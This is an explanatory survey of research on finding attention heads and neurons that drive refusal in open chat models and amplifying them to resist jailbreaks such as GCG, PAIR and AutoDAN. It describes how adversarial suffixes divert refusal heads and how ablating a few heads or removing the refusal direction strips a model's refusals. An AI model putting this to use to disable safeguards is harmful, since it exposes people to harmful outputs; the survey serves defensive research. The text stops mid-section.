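# Amplifying safety-critical attention heads and layers in language models at inference time

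## What does it mean to amplify part of a language model?

Developers train chat models, the language models behind conversational assistants, to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, but the refusals are unreliable. Attackers keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The usual remedy is more training, which requires data and computation and can weaken abilities the model already had. Several research groups have tried a method that needs less of both. They identify the components of a trained model that contribute most to refusing, then multiply the output of those components by a factor above one while the model runs. This requires full access to the model's internals, so the method has been tested on models whose weights anyone can download, mostly with a few billion to a few tens of billions of parameters,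 and not on the largest commercial systems.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps one long vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. The additions come from two kinds of component. Attention heads gather information from earlier tokens. Neurons, which sit in a feed-forward block usually called the MLP, work only on the vector at their own position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues (2021) with this picture of the stream as a shared channel, which each component reads and then adds its output to. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) puts it in one line:

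$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Here $r_l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a_{l,h}$ is the vector that head $h$ of that layer adds, and $m_l$ is the vector that the MLP adds. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) splits the MLP term further into a sum over neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector multiplied by its current activation.

Unrolling the formula from the first layer to the last gives the final vector as the token's starting representation plus one term for every head and neuron in the model. It makes sense to talk about amplifying a part because a researcher can measure, delete or multiply one term without changing the others, at least at the point where the component adds its output.

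### The refusal direction

To find out how much a head contributes to refusing, one needs something to measure its output against. The usual yardstick comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each. They recorded the residual stream at the formatting tokens that come after the instruction and before the answer. The average over the harmful instructions minus the average over the harmless ones is a vector:

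$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each combination of layer and token position yields a candidate $r$. For every model, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts while changing little else. When they removed this direction from the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

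A head's contribution to refusal is the projection of its output onto the refusal direction $r$, which is the dot product of the output with $r$ scaled to length one. The head pushes the model towards refusal if this number is positive and away from it if negative.

Papers compute the direction in different ways. Chu and colleagues use 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model, and average the residual stream over the tokens of the model's own answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts by whether the model refused them. These methods may produce different directions, so a head that scores highly on one might score lower on another.

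Not everyone accepts that there is only one refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026) reviews the later work. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, so a jailbroken model may still register a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. This result gives some support to using a single direction as a measure, though it is little evidence that the direction captures everything. Arditi and colleagues leave open whether their direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

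### Jailbreaks and safety rates

Arditi and colleagues also studied what a jailbreak does inside Qwen 1.8B Chat. They used an adversarial suffix, a string that looks like gibberish but stops the model from refusing when added to the end of a harmful request. The suffix lowered the residual stream's similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless prompt, while a random suffix of the same length did not. The eight heads that normally wrote most strongly along that direction wrote much less, because their attention had moved from the request to the suffix. This result comes from one suffix on one small model, but it shows why a defender might try amplifying the refusal signal.

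Four attacks recur in this literature, and Chu and colleagues ran all of them:

- GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, optimises a suffix token by token with the help of the model's gradients.
- PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request over several rounds in light of the target's replies.
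- AutoDAN evolves fluent, readable prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- ADV-LLM, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, is a language model tuned on its own successful suffixes to write new ones.

An attack is adaptive when the attacker optimises it against the defended model. Prompts carried over from the undefended model make an easier test.

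Each attack produces hundreds of answers, and researchers usually use a second model, called a judge model, to classify each one as safe or harmful. The safety rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a safe answer, and the attack success rate is the share that get a harmful one. Chu and colleagues use Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses WildGuard and reports the share of harmful prompts that the tested model rejects. A human annotator agreed with WildGuard on 525 of 540 answers.

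Judges do not always agree that well. Chu and colleagues had a human, Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 score the same 100 answers, drawn from original and amplified models under GCG. On the answers from amplified models, the human gave a safety rate of 94%, Claude 96% and Llama Guard 78%. The human was instructed to count incoherent text as safe, which inflates the safety rate of any defence that damages the model. String matching, where a script looks for stock refusal phrases, is even cruder. The phrase list that Chu and colleagues use as a cross-check includes "However" and "Instead", so a harmful answer containing either word is counted as safe.

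A model can get a perfect safety rate by refusing every request, so most papers also measure over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful. A typical test prompt is "How do I shoot a goal in football?", which Obidov and colleagues take from the XSTest benchmark.

### Multiplying is a kind of adding

Let $o$ be the vector that an attention head adds to the residual stream at some token. Amplifying the head means replacing $o$ with $\alpha o$, where $\alpha$ is the scaling factor. Values above 1 amplify, values below 1 attenuate, and 1 leaves the model as it was. The vector gets longer or shorter and keeps its direction. The same thing in another form:

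$$\alpha o = o + (\alpha - 1)\,o$$

Scaling a head's output $o$ by $\alpha$ is the same as leaving the head unchanged and adding $(\alpha-1)o$. With $\alpha = 2$, the added vector is a second copy of the head's output. For a fixed $\alpha$, the size of the added vector is proportional to the size of the head's output on the prompt, so it is close to zero when the head writes almost nothing.

By contrast, Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the same vector at every token of every prompt, which *IDEEA* (2026) calls input-independent steering. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) compared multiplying with adding in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. They learned either one multiplier or one free vector for each of many locations in small models, and tried to change the answer on two synthetic tasks, for instance from Berlin to Paris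 as the capital of Germany. The multipliers did about as well as the vectors, with 912 learned numbers instead of 1,459,200 for a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL. Swapping one capital for another is very different from refusing a dangerous request, so the result shows only that scaling can steer a model. A multiplier is also limited to strengthening, weakening or reversing what a component already writes.

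Amplifying refusal heads pushes a model towards refusal more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but the size of the gap varies between models. Refusal heads are safety heads (attention heads that a stated test finds important for refusing harmful requests) whose output points along the refusal direction while the model generates its answer. Chu and colleagues measured how much these heads contribute along that direction. In Qwen3-4B, their mean contribution at the last prompt token was 0.976 on harmful prompts, 0.356 on harmless prompts written to look harmful, and −0.054 on school mathematics problems. Doubling the heads' output adds those amounts again, so a harmful prompt gets nearly three times the push of a harmless lookalike, and a maths problem gets a slight push away from refusal. The gap is much smaller in LLaMA-2-7B, where the contribution was 0.235 on harmful prompts and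 0.148 on plainly neutral ones, so doubling pushes a neutral prompt towards refusal almost two-thirds as hard as a harmful one.

Input dependence is also a weakness under attack. If a suffix has drawn a head's attention away from the harmful words, the head writes little, and doubling its output still leaves it small. A fixed vector avoids this problem because it does not depend on the input.

### From a runtime change to a weight edit

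Before a head's result reaches the residual stream, it passes through a matrix of learned weights, the output projection $W$. If $z$ is the head's result before that step, then $o = Wz$. Matrix multiplication is linear, so

$$\alpha o = W(\alpha z) = (\alpha W)z$$

Multiplying $z$ by $\alpha$ each time the model runs gives the same result as multiplying $W$ by $\alpha$ once and saving the file. Chu and colleagues do both, scaling at runtime in some experiments and permanently editing the weights in others. They treat neurons the same way, by scaling the fixed vector that each neuron writes. The edited model has the same architecture and needs no extra computation to run.

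This works only for a constant factor. Obidov and colleagues compute a new $\alpha$ at each token of the prompt from the head's query vector (the vector that determines where the head attends) and stop scaling once the answer begins, so no single saved matrix can reproduce their method.

Anyone who holds the model file and knows the weight edit can also reverse it by dividing by $\alpha$. Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent weight edit can remove the refusal direction too. Amplification therefore helps mainly when a company hosts the model and attackers can only send it prompts, as Obidov and colleagues assume.

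### A toy example

As an invented example, suppose that three heads write +0.6, +0.1 and −0.2 along the refusal direction when the model receives a harmful prompt, for a total of 0.5. Doubling the first head's output raises the total to 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.1, more than twice the original. Doubling the third head's output instead lowers it to 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3, which moves the model closer to complying.

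The example now includes two more prompts. On a harmless prompt, the first head contributes only +0.05. On a jailbroken version of the harmful prompt, an added suffix reduces the first head's contribution to +0.2. The other two heads contribute the same amounts on every prompt. The last column shows a fixed addition of +0.6, which equals what doubling the first head adds on the harmful prompt.

| Prompt (invented) | Unchanged | First head doubled | Third head doubled | Fixed +0.6 added |
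|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Harmless | −0.05 | 0.0 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Harmful with jailbreak suffix | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Doubling the right head barely changes the signal on the harmless prompt, whereas the fixed push raises it above the level of an ordinary harmful prompt. The fixed push works better on the jailbroken prompt, where doubling recovers only part of the lost signal. Scaling the head by 3 would bring the signal back to 0.5.

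### Why the real effect is not linear

In real models, multiplying by ten is not necessarily better than doubling, although the table suggests it is. One reason is layer normalisation. Before each head or MLP reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to a roughly standard length, so the effect of the refusal signal downstream depends on the share of the vector that lies along the refusal direction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everything else in the stream has length 1. A refusal component of 0.5 then makes up $0.5/\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2} \approx 0.45$ of the normalised vector, and a component of 1.1 makes up about 0.74. The component is 2.2 times as large, but the next layer receives only about 1.65 times as much of it. The share of everything else, which includes whatever the model needs to give a sensible answer, falls from 0.89 to 0.67.

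The effect of scaling is hard to predict for other reasons too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the simple sum leaves out, among other things, the softmax functions that set attention weights and the non-linear functions inside MLPs. A head also writes in many directions besides refusal, and scaling it multiplies all of them. When a defender scales heads in several layers, the later heads read a residual stream that the earlier ones have already altered, so their output changes even before it is scaled. Even for a plain added vector, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) derives a clean linear effect on attention only by ignoring layer normalisation, which the paper calls a strong assumption. Researchers therefore pick $\alpha$ by trial. When Chu and colleagues tried factors of 3 and 4 on too many heads at once, several models became less safe than they were without amplification.

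## How do researchers find the heads that matter for safety?

Scaling a head is only useful if that head matters for safety. Even a small model like LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The direct way to test them is to disable each head in turn, have the model answer a set of harmful prompts, and count the harmful answers. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this would take about 850 hours for LLaMA-2-7B on a single A100, a data-centre GPU.

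Researchers therefore use scores that take less compute. Some measure what changes when a head is switched off, while others measure where the head attends or what it writes into the residual stream. A newer approach trains a mask, instead of using scores, to select a whole set of components at once.

### Switching off one head

Zhou and colleagues call their score Ships, short for Safety Head Important Score. For a harmful prompt $q$ and a head $h$ it is

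$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta\setminus h)\big)$$

Here $p(q;\theta)$ gives the intact model's probabilities for each possible next token after the prompt, and $\theta\setminus h$ is the same model with head $h$ ablated. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the ablated model's probabilities differ from the intact model's, and is zero if they are the same.

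The score needs only the start of the model's response, which saves most of the computation. Zhou and colleagues justify this with two earlier findings. Models refuse very different harmful prompts in nearly the same way, and they contain so much redundancy that removing most heads has little effect. Zhou and colleagues reason that if removing a head does move the probabilities away from the usual refusal, the model is most likely moving towards answering the prompt.

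The formula does not check this, because a divergence has no sign. Suppose that a model begins with a refusal with probability 0.9 and with a helpful answer with probability 0.1. Ablating one head changes this to 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

Ablating another head raises the probability of refusal to 0.999. That head was suppressing refusal, yet its score is also about 0.37. Confusing the two kinds of head is less likely in a model that already refuses almost everything, since there is little compliance left to remove. An ablation that turns the output into nonsense would also score highly.

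### Two ways to ablate a head

An attention head first computes attention weights, which set how much it takes from each earlier token, and then adds up those tokens' value vectors in those proportions. Zhou and colleagues ablate a head at either step by multiplying one of its weight matrices by a very small number $\epsilon$, such as 0.00001.

Multiplying the query matrix or the key matrix by $\epsilon$ flattens the attention weights. These weights come out of a softmax, a function that turns raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_N$ into positive numbers that add up to one. With $\epsilon$ inside it,

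$$\text{softmax}(\epsilon z)_i \approx \frac{1+\epsilon z_i}{N+\epsilon\sum_j z_j} \rightarrow \frac{1}{N}$$

The head now spreads its attention evenly over every token so far. On a ten-token prompt, the last position gives a tenth of its attention to each token, whether it is "bomb" or "a". The head still writes to the residual stream, but its output is an average over the whole prompt. Zhou and colleagues call this Undifferentiated Attention.

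Multiplying the value matrix by $\epsilon$ instead shrinks the head's output from $o$ to $\epsilon o$, because the value matrix is outside the softmax. Amplification is the same operation with a scaling factor above 1 rather than close to 0.

In LLaMA-2, flattening the heads that ranked highest under flattening raised the attack success rate by roughly 0.6 to 0.7, while shrinking those that ranked highest under shrinking changed it by at most 0.03. Zhou and colleagues infer that safety heads matter mainly because they extract the harmful part of the prompt. They also suspect that other heads can make up for a missing output, so shrinking may make an important head look unimportant.

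Another possible explanation, which the comparison cannot exclude, is that a flattened head may do damage by adding a vector that later layers do not normally receive. Under either explanation, a high score under flattening is weak evidence that amplifying the head would help, because amplification changes the size of the head's output but not its attention weights.

### Scoring a head on a whole dataset

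A score for one prompt may reflect something peculiar to that prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a version of Ships for a whole set of harmful prompts. It works in four steps:

1. Run every harmful prompt through the intact model, record the residual stream at the top layer, and stack the vectors into a matrix $M$ with one row per prompt.
2. Factor the matrix by singular value decomposition, $M = U\Sigma V^T$. The first few columns of $U$ capture the main patterns in how the prompts differ from one another.
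3. Ablate head $h$, run the same prompts again, and obtain a second matrix of patterns, $U_h$.
4. Compare the two sets of columns by their principal angles, which measure how far one subspace is tilted away from another, and add the angles up.

In symbols,

$$\text{Ships}(Q,h) = \sum_{r} \cos^{-1}(\sigma_r)$$

where $Q$ is the set of prompts and $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th singular value that comes from comparing the leading columns of $U$ with those of $U_h$. If the subspaces coincide, every $\sigma_r$ is 1 and every angle is 0. If two columns are kept and the singular values are 1 and 0.5, the angles are 0 and 60 degrees, so the score is 60 degrees, or about 1.05 in radians.

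The calculation uses neither a measure of refusal nor harmless prompts, so a head that the model needs for reading any text could also get a high score. Zhou and colleagues checked for this afterwards and found that ablating the top heads only slightly reduced LLaMA-2's performance on five standard question-answering and reasoning tests, which supports their choice of heads.

The heads that matter most may depend on the prompt format. Zhou and colleagues gave the model either the bare request or a plain "Query" and "Answer" layout, without a system prompt or the chat format each model was trained on. They wanted to use the same input for every model and to isolate the safety built into the weights. However, a deployed chat model always receives its own format, and Arditi and colleagues measured their refusal direction at those formatting tokens.

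### Adding heads to a group

Heads may also work together, so the best group is not necessarily the heads with the best individual scores. Testing every group is impractical, because 1,024 heads can form about 178 million groups of three. Zhou and colleagues instead use a greedy search called Sahara, which starts with an empty group. In each round, it tries every head in the model, ablates that head along with those already in the group, computes the dataset version of Ships, and keeps the head that gives the highest score. Finding a group of three in LLaMA-2 takes about 3,000 trials. Zhou and colleagues usually stop at five heads or fewer.

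A greedy search can miss redundant heads. If two heads carry the same signal and either one is enough, ablating one changes almost nothing, so neither head gets into the group on its own. This may be a real limitation, since Zhou and colleagues point to redundancy as the reason some safety heads look unimportant.

### Where a head attends

Chu and colleagues look for harmful detection heads in another way, by comparing attention within their 51 pairs of harmful and neutral prompts. Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. The detection score of a head is

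$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(A_h(x_{\text{harm}})[-1,t] - A_h(x_{\text{neut}})[-1,t]\big)\right]$$

$T$ is the set of positions where the two prompts differ, and $A_h(x)[-1,t]$ is the share of the head's attention from the last token of the prompt to position $t$. The average is over all pairs. If a head puts 30% of its attention on "bomb" and 5% on "model" at the same position in the other prompt, that pair contributes 0.25. A head that always attends to the object of the sentence, whatever it is, scores about 0. Chu and colleagues take the top 3% of heads, which is about 31 in a model with 1,024.

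Unlike Ships, this score includes a harmless comparison for every harmful prompt. Its main weakness is that it doesn't measure what the head writes. A head might attend strongly to "bomb" but write only that the word is a noun. "Bomb" and "model" also differ in more than harmfulness, and 51 pairs may not average out every such difference. The score also covers only attention from the last token, so it would miss a head that attends to the harmful word from an earlier position and writes information there for later heads to read.

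Chu and colleagues tested whether the chosen heads respond specifically to harm by measuring how much they write along the refusal direction on different kinds of input. In Qwen3-4B, the values were 0.276 on harmful prompts, 0.082 on harmless prompts written to look harmful, and 0.019 on school mathematics problems. In LLaMA-2-7B, they were 0.065, 0.017 and 0.006. The chosen heads write three to four times as much on harmful prompts as on harmless lookalikes, a wider gap than the refusal heads show in the same models.

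Chu and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the refusal heads depend on the detection heads. They ran a harmful prompt and replaced the detection heads' output with their output from the matching neutral prompt, leaving everything upstream unchanged. In five of six models, this closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in refusal-head contribution between the harmful and neutral runs. The reverse swap, which put the harmful output into the neutral run, closed 39.4% to 70.6% in those models. In LLaMA-3-8B, the two swaps closed only 0.7% and 18.2% of the gap. They suggest that the pathway in that model is more diffuse or partly bypassed.

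The experiment shows that in most of the models the detection heads as a group affect refusal. It does not validate the ranking within the group, because it swapped all the heads at once. It also leaves most of the gap in the forward direction unexplained, so the refusal heads must get much of their signal from elsewhere.

### What a head writes

The most direct way to score a head for amplification is to project its output onto the refusal direction, since scaling the head by $\alpha$ adds $\alpha - 1$ times that projection. Two groups use different versions of this score.

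Chu and colleagues use it to find refusal heads. From the model's answers to the paired prompts they compute a separate refusal direction $d$ for each layer. They then average what a head writes over the tokens of each answer to a harmful prompt, $o_h(y_{\text{harm}})$, and take the dot product:

$$c_h = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle o_h(y_{\text{harm}}),\, d\rangle\big]$$

They call $c_h$ the refusal alignment coefficient, and they keep the heads with the largest positive values.

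The formula could affect the ranking in two ways. First, it does not scale $d$ to length one, so heads that write the same amount along $d$ get larger scores in layers where harmful and neutral answers lie farther apart. If that distance grows with depth, the ranking leans towards late heads. Second, it averages over harmful answers only, so a head that writes along $d$ on every prompt scores as well as one that does so only when the model should refuse. This may partly explain why the refusal heads in LLaMA-2-7B push neutral prompts towards refusal almost two-thirds as hard as harmful ones.

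Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, project onto the single direction that Arditi and colleagues' method selects for the whole model. They measure each head at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything:

$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\|r\|}$$

RDSHA (Refusal Direction-Guided Safety Head Ablation) ranks the heads separately for each harmful prompt and ablates the top ones. Scores from different layers are comparable because the refusal direction $r$ is the same for every head. However, the score is an absolute value, so a head that writes strongly against refusal scores as high as one that writes equally strongly for it.

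The invented numbers below show what this does to a list that someone then uses for amplification.

| Head | Writes along the refusal direction | Rank by signed score | Rank by absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| C | +0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | +0.1 | 3 | 4 |

The four heads' scores add up to 0.5. Doubling the top two by signed score, A and C, raises the total to 1.4. Doubling the top two by absolute value, A and B, raises it only to 0.6, because B reduces refusal, so doubling it cancels most of what A adds. Doubling B alone lowers the total to 0.

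Huang and colleagues designed RDSHA to show how much a model depends on a few heads, and then to train models that depend on them less, rather than to pick heads for amplification. The missing sign limits their own analysis too. They found that jailbreak prompts lower the combined score of the top eight heads in LLaMA-2, but that the score of head 16.15 (head 15 in layer 16) rose under one jailbreak, which searches at random for a suffix that works. Because RDSHA uses the absolute value, we can't tell whether that head was pushing harder for refusal or had started to push against it. Anyone who wants to amplify the heads on an RDSHA list should first recompute the projections with the sign.

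Both projection scores measure only what a head writes along the refusal direction. An early head that detects a harmful request and passes this information to later heads along a different direction scores close to zero, even if the refusal depends on it.

### Training a mask to find a whole circuit

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, object that scores of this kind tend to pick out separate components, when refusal may depend on a circuit, meaning a set of components that together do the job. Their method searches for the set directly. Every head and every neuron gets a trainable number $z$, which determines a mask:

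$$m = \text{sigmoid}(z), \qquad \hat{m} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The component's output is multiplied by $\hat m$, so 1 keeps it and 0 removes it. Each $z$ starts at 0.2, which makes $m$ about 0.55. Every component therefore begins switched on, but a small change is enough to switch it off. The general form of the objective is

$$\min_z\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y|x;\text{full model})\,\|\,p(y|x;\text{masked model})\big)\Big] + \lambda\sum m$$

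The first term keeps the masked model's behaviour close to the full model's. The second penalises every component that stays on, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Gradient descent cannot train a hard switch directly, because a tiny change in $z$ usually leaves $\hat m$ unchanged, and the gradient is then zero. Yu and colleagues use a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which runs the model with the hard 0 or 1 but computes gradients as if $\hat m$ were the smooth $m$. The alternative is to train with fractional masks and round them at the end, but then the final model differs from the one that was trained. Without the estimator, ablating the resulting circuit raised the attack success rate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to only 21.1%, compared with 96.9% with it.

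For refusal, the researchers train two masks together. The first should leave a small circuit that refuses harmful requests by itself, and the second should leave most of the model, with its general abilities but without its refusals. An additional loss term penalises overlap between the two. Training makes 100 passes over 100 examples, takes about 30 minutes and needs only one A100.

The search returns an unranked set whose size depends a good deal on the set-up. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, researchers had to remove 3.03% of the heads (31 of 1,024) and 0.79% of the neurons to eliminate the refusals. The small circuit that could refuse on its own had fewer heads (0.32%) but more neurons (1.38%). Yu and colleagues describe both as the safety circuit, though the first has about nine times as many heads as the second.

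Their evidence that the small circuit is sufficient is also weak. They report an attack success rate of 0%, but a model stripped of almost all its neurons could reach that figure by producing nonsense. The evidence for the larger set is better, because the model still scored 64.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after the set was removed, compared with 69.7% before.

When Yu and colleagues restricted the search to heads, it chose 91 of them (8.89%), and removing these had a weaker effect than removing the 31 heads and the neurons chosen in the mixed search. The number of safety heads found therefore depends on what else the method can select. It also depends on the penalty for selecting each component, which they set six times higher for heads than for neurons in the mixed search.

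### What the methods cost

The table compares the work that each method needs for one model.

| Method | What it measures | Keeps the sign? | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships with Sahara, Zhou and colleagues | Change in the model's internal state when a head is ablated | No | A separate run for every head and prompt, repeated for each head added; about 6 GPU hours |
| Detection score, Chu and colleagues | Extra attention to the harmful word | Yes | One run for each of 102 prompts |
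| Refusal alignment coefficient, Chu and colleagues | Writing along the refusal direction during the answer | Yes | One full answer for each of 102 prompts |
| RDSHA, Huang and colleagues | Amount of writing along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt | No | One run per harmful prompt, plus finding the direction |
| SafeSeek, Yu and colleagues | Whether a set of components can produce or remove refusals | Does not apply | Mask training, about 30 minutes |

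Ships takes 6 GPU hours, compared with 850 for generating full answers of up to 128 tokens. Zhou and colleagues extrapolated the larger number from partial runs, so it is rough, but one would expect a saving of this size from skipping the generation.

The attention and projection scores take even less compute, because a single run gives the score of every head in the model. But they only measure what a head does, and a head can attend to "bomb" or write along the refusal direction without the model's behaviour depending on it. Chu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues therefore both follow their scores with ablations. Ships and SafeSeek intervene on the model from the start.

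Compute hardly matters to a defender, since all of these methods run once per model and even 6 GPU hours is little compared with retraining. The choice between them should depend on whether they find heads worth amplifying.

### How far the lists agree

On present evidence, the methods do not find the same heads. The clearest case comes from a single paper, in which Zhou and colleagues scored every head in LLaMA-2 with the dataset version of Ships, once with flattening and once with shrinking. The two top-ten lists had very little overlap. The flattening list was also more consistent across sets of harmful prompts, while the shrinking list varied somewhat. This is awkward for amplification, because it resembles shrinking more than flattening.

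Ships and RDSHA also identify different heads in the same model. In LLaMA-2, Zhou and colleagues single out head 26 in layer 2, while Huang and colleagues find that heads 12.0, 12.1, 16.0 and 16.30 rank among the top 50 for all 50 of their harmful prompts. Huang and colleagues note that their heads are in the middle and later layers, while Sahara's are mainly in the early ones.

Both results may be right. Ablating an early head changes the input to almost every later layer, so Ships can give a high score to a head that writes nothing along the refusal direction. RDSHA would miss such a head and find the later heads that turn its signal into a refusal. Chu and colleagues' results fit this account, since they find detection heads mostly in early and middle layers and describe refusal heads as a later stage. But nobody has shown that head 2.26 does the same job as their detection heads.

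Definitions also vary between papers. Yu and colleagues describe Ships as the average fall in the probability of a refusal when a head is removed, with rises counted as zero. That score would be useful for amplification because it leaves out heads whose removal strengthens refusal, but Zhou and colleagues give a different formula. Anyone comparing published lists of heads has to check which version the researchers computed.

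Agreement is much better when researchers keep the method and change the data slightly. Chu and colleagues identified the components five times, each time using a random 80% of their 51 pairs. They compared the lists by Jaccard overlap, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For refusal heads, the overlap ranged from 0.79 in Guanaco-7B to 0.97 in LLaMA-3-8B. With lists of 31 heads, 0.79 means two lists share about 27. Two random lists of that length would usually share one head or none.

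This is an undemanding test because any two samples share about 33 of their 41 pairs, and all the pairs come from the same source. The result is only weak evidence that a different set of prompts would lead to the same heads. Guanaco gave safe answers to only 64% of plain harmful prompts, compared with 99% or 100% for the other five models, so some of the "refusals" used for its refusal direction were probably not refusals. This may explain its low figure.

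Chu and colleagues report no overlap figure for the detection heads. This is a gap because the detection score depends most directly on the particular words in the pairs.

Zhou and colleagues also compared LLaMA-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, two models that different developers fine-tuned from the same base model. The two models' top heads overlapped considerably under both ablations. They take this as a sign that pre-training determines much of where the safety heads are. If they are right, a defender could reuse one list of heads for several models built on the same base, though reusing it for amplification would need testing.

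## Do a few heads really carry a model's refusals?

Research groups identify different heads as important for refusal in the same model, but nearly all report that a small set matters far more than the rest. Amplification depends on this concentration. If a thousand heads contributed equally to refusing, doubling any thirty of them would raise the refusal signal by about 3%.

Most of the evidence comes from ablation. It suggests that a few tens of heads, usually together with some neurons, matter a great deal in most of the small open models. The stronger claim that one or three heads carry refusal rests largely on one model and one way of ablating heads.

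### One head in Llama-2

Zhou and colleagues were the first to report that altering a single attention head can weaken a model's refusals. For each harmful request, they flattened the attention of the head with the highest Ships score in Llama-2-7B-Chat and had the model write up to 128 tokens. The average attack success rate over three collections of harmful requests rose from 0.04 to 0.64, although the edit altered only 0.006% of the parameters. In Vicuna-7B, which refuses less reliably even without the edit, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

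Because the choice of head changed with the request, this experiment can't show that any single head matters for every request. Zhou and colleagues therefore also flattened one fixed head for a whole collection of requests. The attack success rate still rose by 0.63 on MaliciousInstruct and by 0.58 on JailbreakBench. Flattening three heads, or 0.018% of the parameters, brought the rate to 0.72. Earlier methods changed about 5% of the parameters to do similar damage. When they flattened each of the 1,024 heads in turn, head 2.26 had the largest effect and most had almost none.

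The plain prompt layout inflates the headline figure of 0.64. With Meta's official chat format and a one-line system prompt, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests and the ablated model answered more than 30%. That is still a serious failure, but it is about half the headline figure and closer to what a deployed model would do.

The scoring is rough too. A script counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, ran to at least 32 tokens and did not repeat itself, so fluent text unrelated to the request would count as harmful. The list also includes "However", like the one Chu and colleagues use, so the script misses some harmful answers that contain that word. Zhou and colleagues inspected outputs by hand to improve the list but give no error rate.

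Flattening may also damage more than refusal. In some examples, the ablated model received a long system prompt forbidding harmful content, followed by a harmful request, and returned part of the system prompt instead of refusing or answering.

Shrinking a head's output is a better guide to the effects of amplification than the other kind of ablation. The table shows how much each kind raised the attack success rate, averaged over groups of one to five heads. Each cell gives the increase on MaliciousInstruct, then on JailbreakBench.

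| Model | How they chose the heads | Attention flattened | Output shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Once for the whole collection | +0.68 / +0.63 | +0.02 / 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | Afresh for each request | +0.46 / +0.50 | +0.22 / +0.30 |
| Vicuna-7B | Once for the whole collection | +0.11 / +0.33 | +0.13 / +0.08 |
| Vicuna-7B | Afresh for each request | +0.20 / +0.33 | +0.15 / +0.10 |

Shrinking a fixed list of up to five heads had almost no effect in Llama-2. Shrinking heads chosen separately for each request did have an effect, so the outputs of individual heads do matter, but which heads matter seems to vary between requests. This is a problem for a defender who edits the weights, because the defender has to fix the list in advance. The large gap between flattening and shrinking also looks specific to Llama-2, since the two had about the same effect on MaliciousInstruct in Vicuna.

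### A few tens of heads

Removing the outputs of more heads has a much larger effect. Huang and colleagues zeroed the heads that RDSHA ranked highest for each of 50 harmful prompts and had Llama Guard judge the answers. In their examples, Qwen-7B began to comply after they removed 20 heads, Llama-2 and Qwen2-7B after 40, and Llama-3 after 50. Fifty heads are about 5% of a model with 1,024. Because the top-ranked heads for Llama-2 were so similar across prompts, choosing heads separately for each prompt probably mattered less here than it did for Zhou and colleagues.

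The experiment did not include a comparison in which the same number of random heads were removed, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from losing any 50 heads. Removing more heads clearly caused general damage. With around 200 removed, the models wrote very short or incoherent answers. Qwen replied that it did not understand the request in 4% of answers after 100 heads were removed and in 46% after 200. These replies are harmless, but they are not refusals.

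Chu and colleagues tested ablation on harmful prompts with GCG attack suffixes. They zeroed the top 1%, 3% and 5% of the components they had identified, which include detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons. The table gives the share of safe answers. Its last two columns give their patching results for each model, as the share of the gap in refusal-head contribution that each swap closed.

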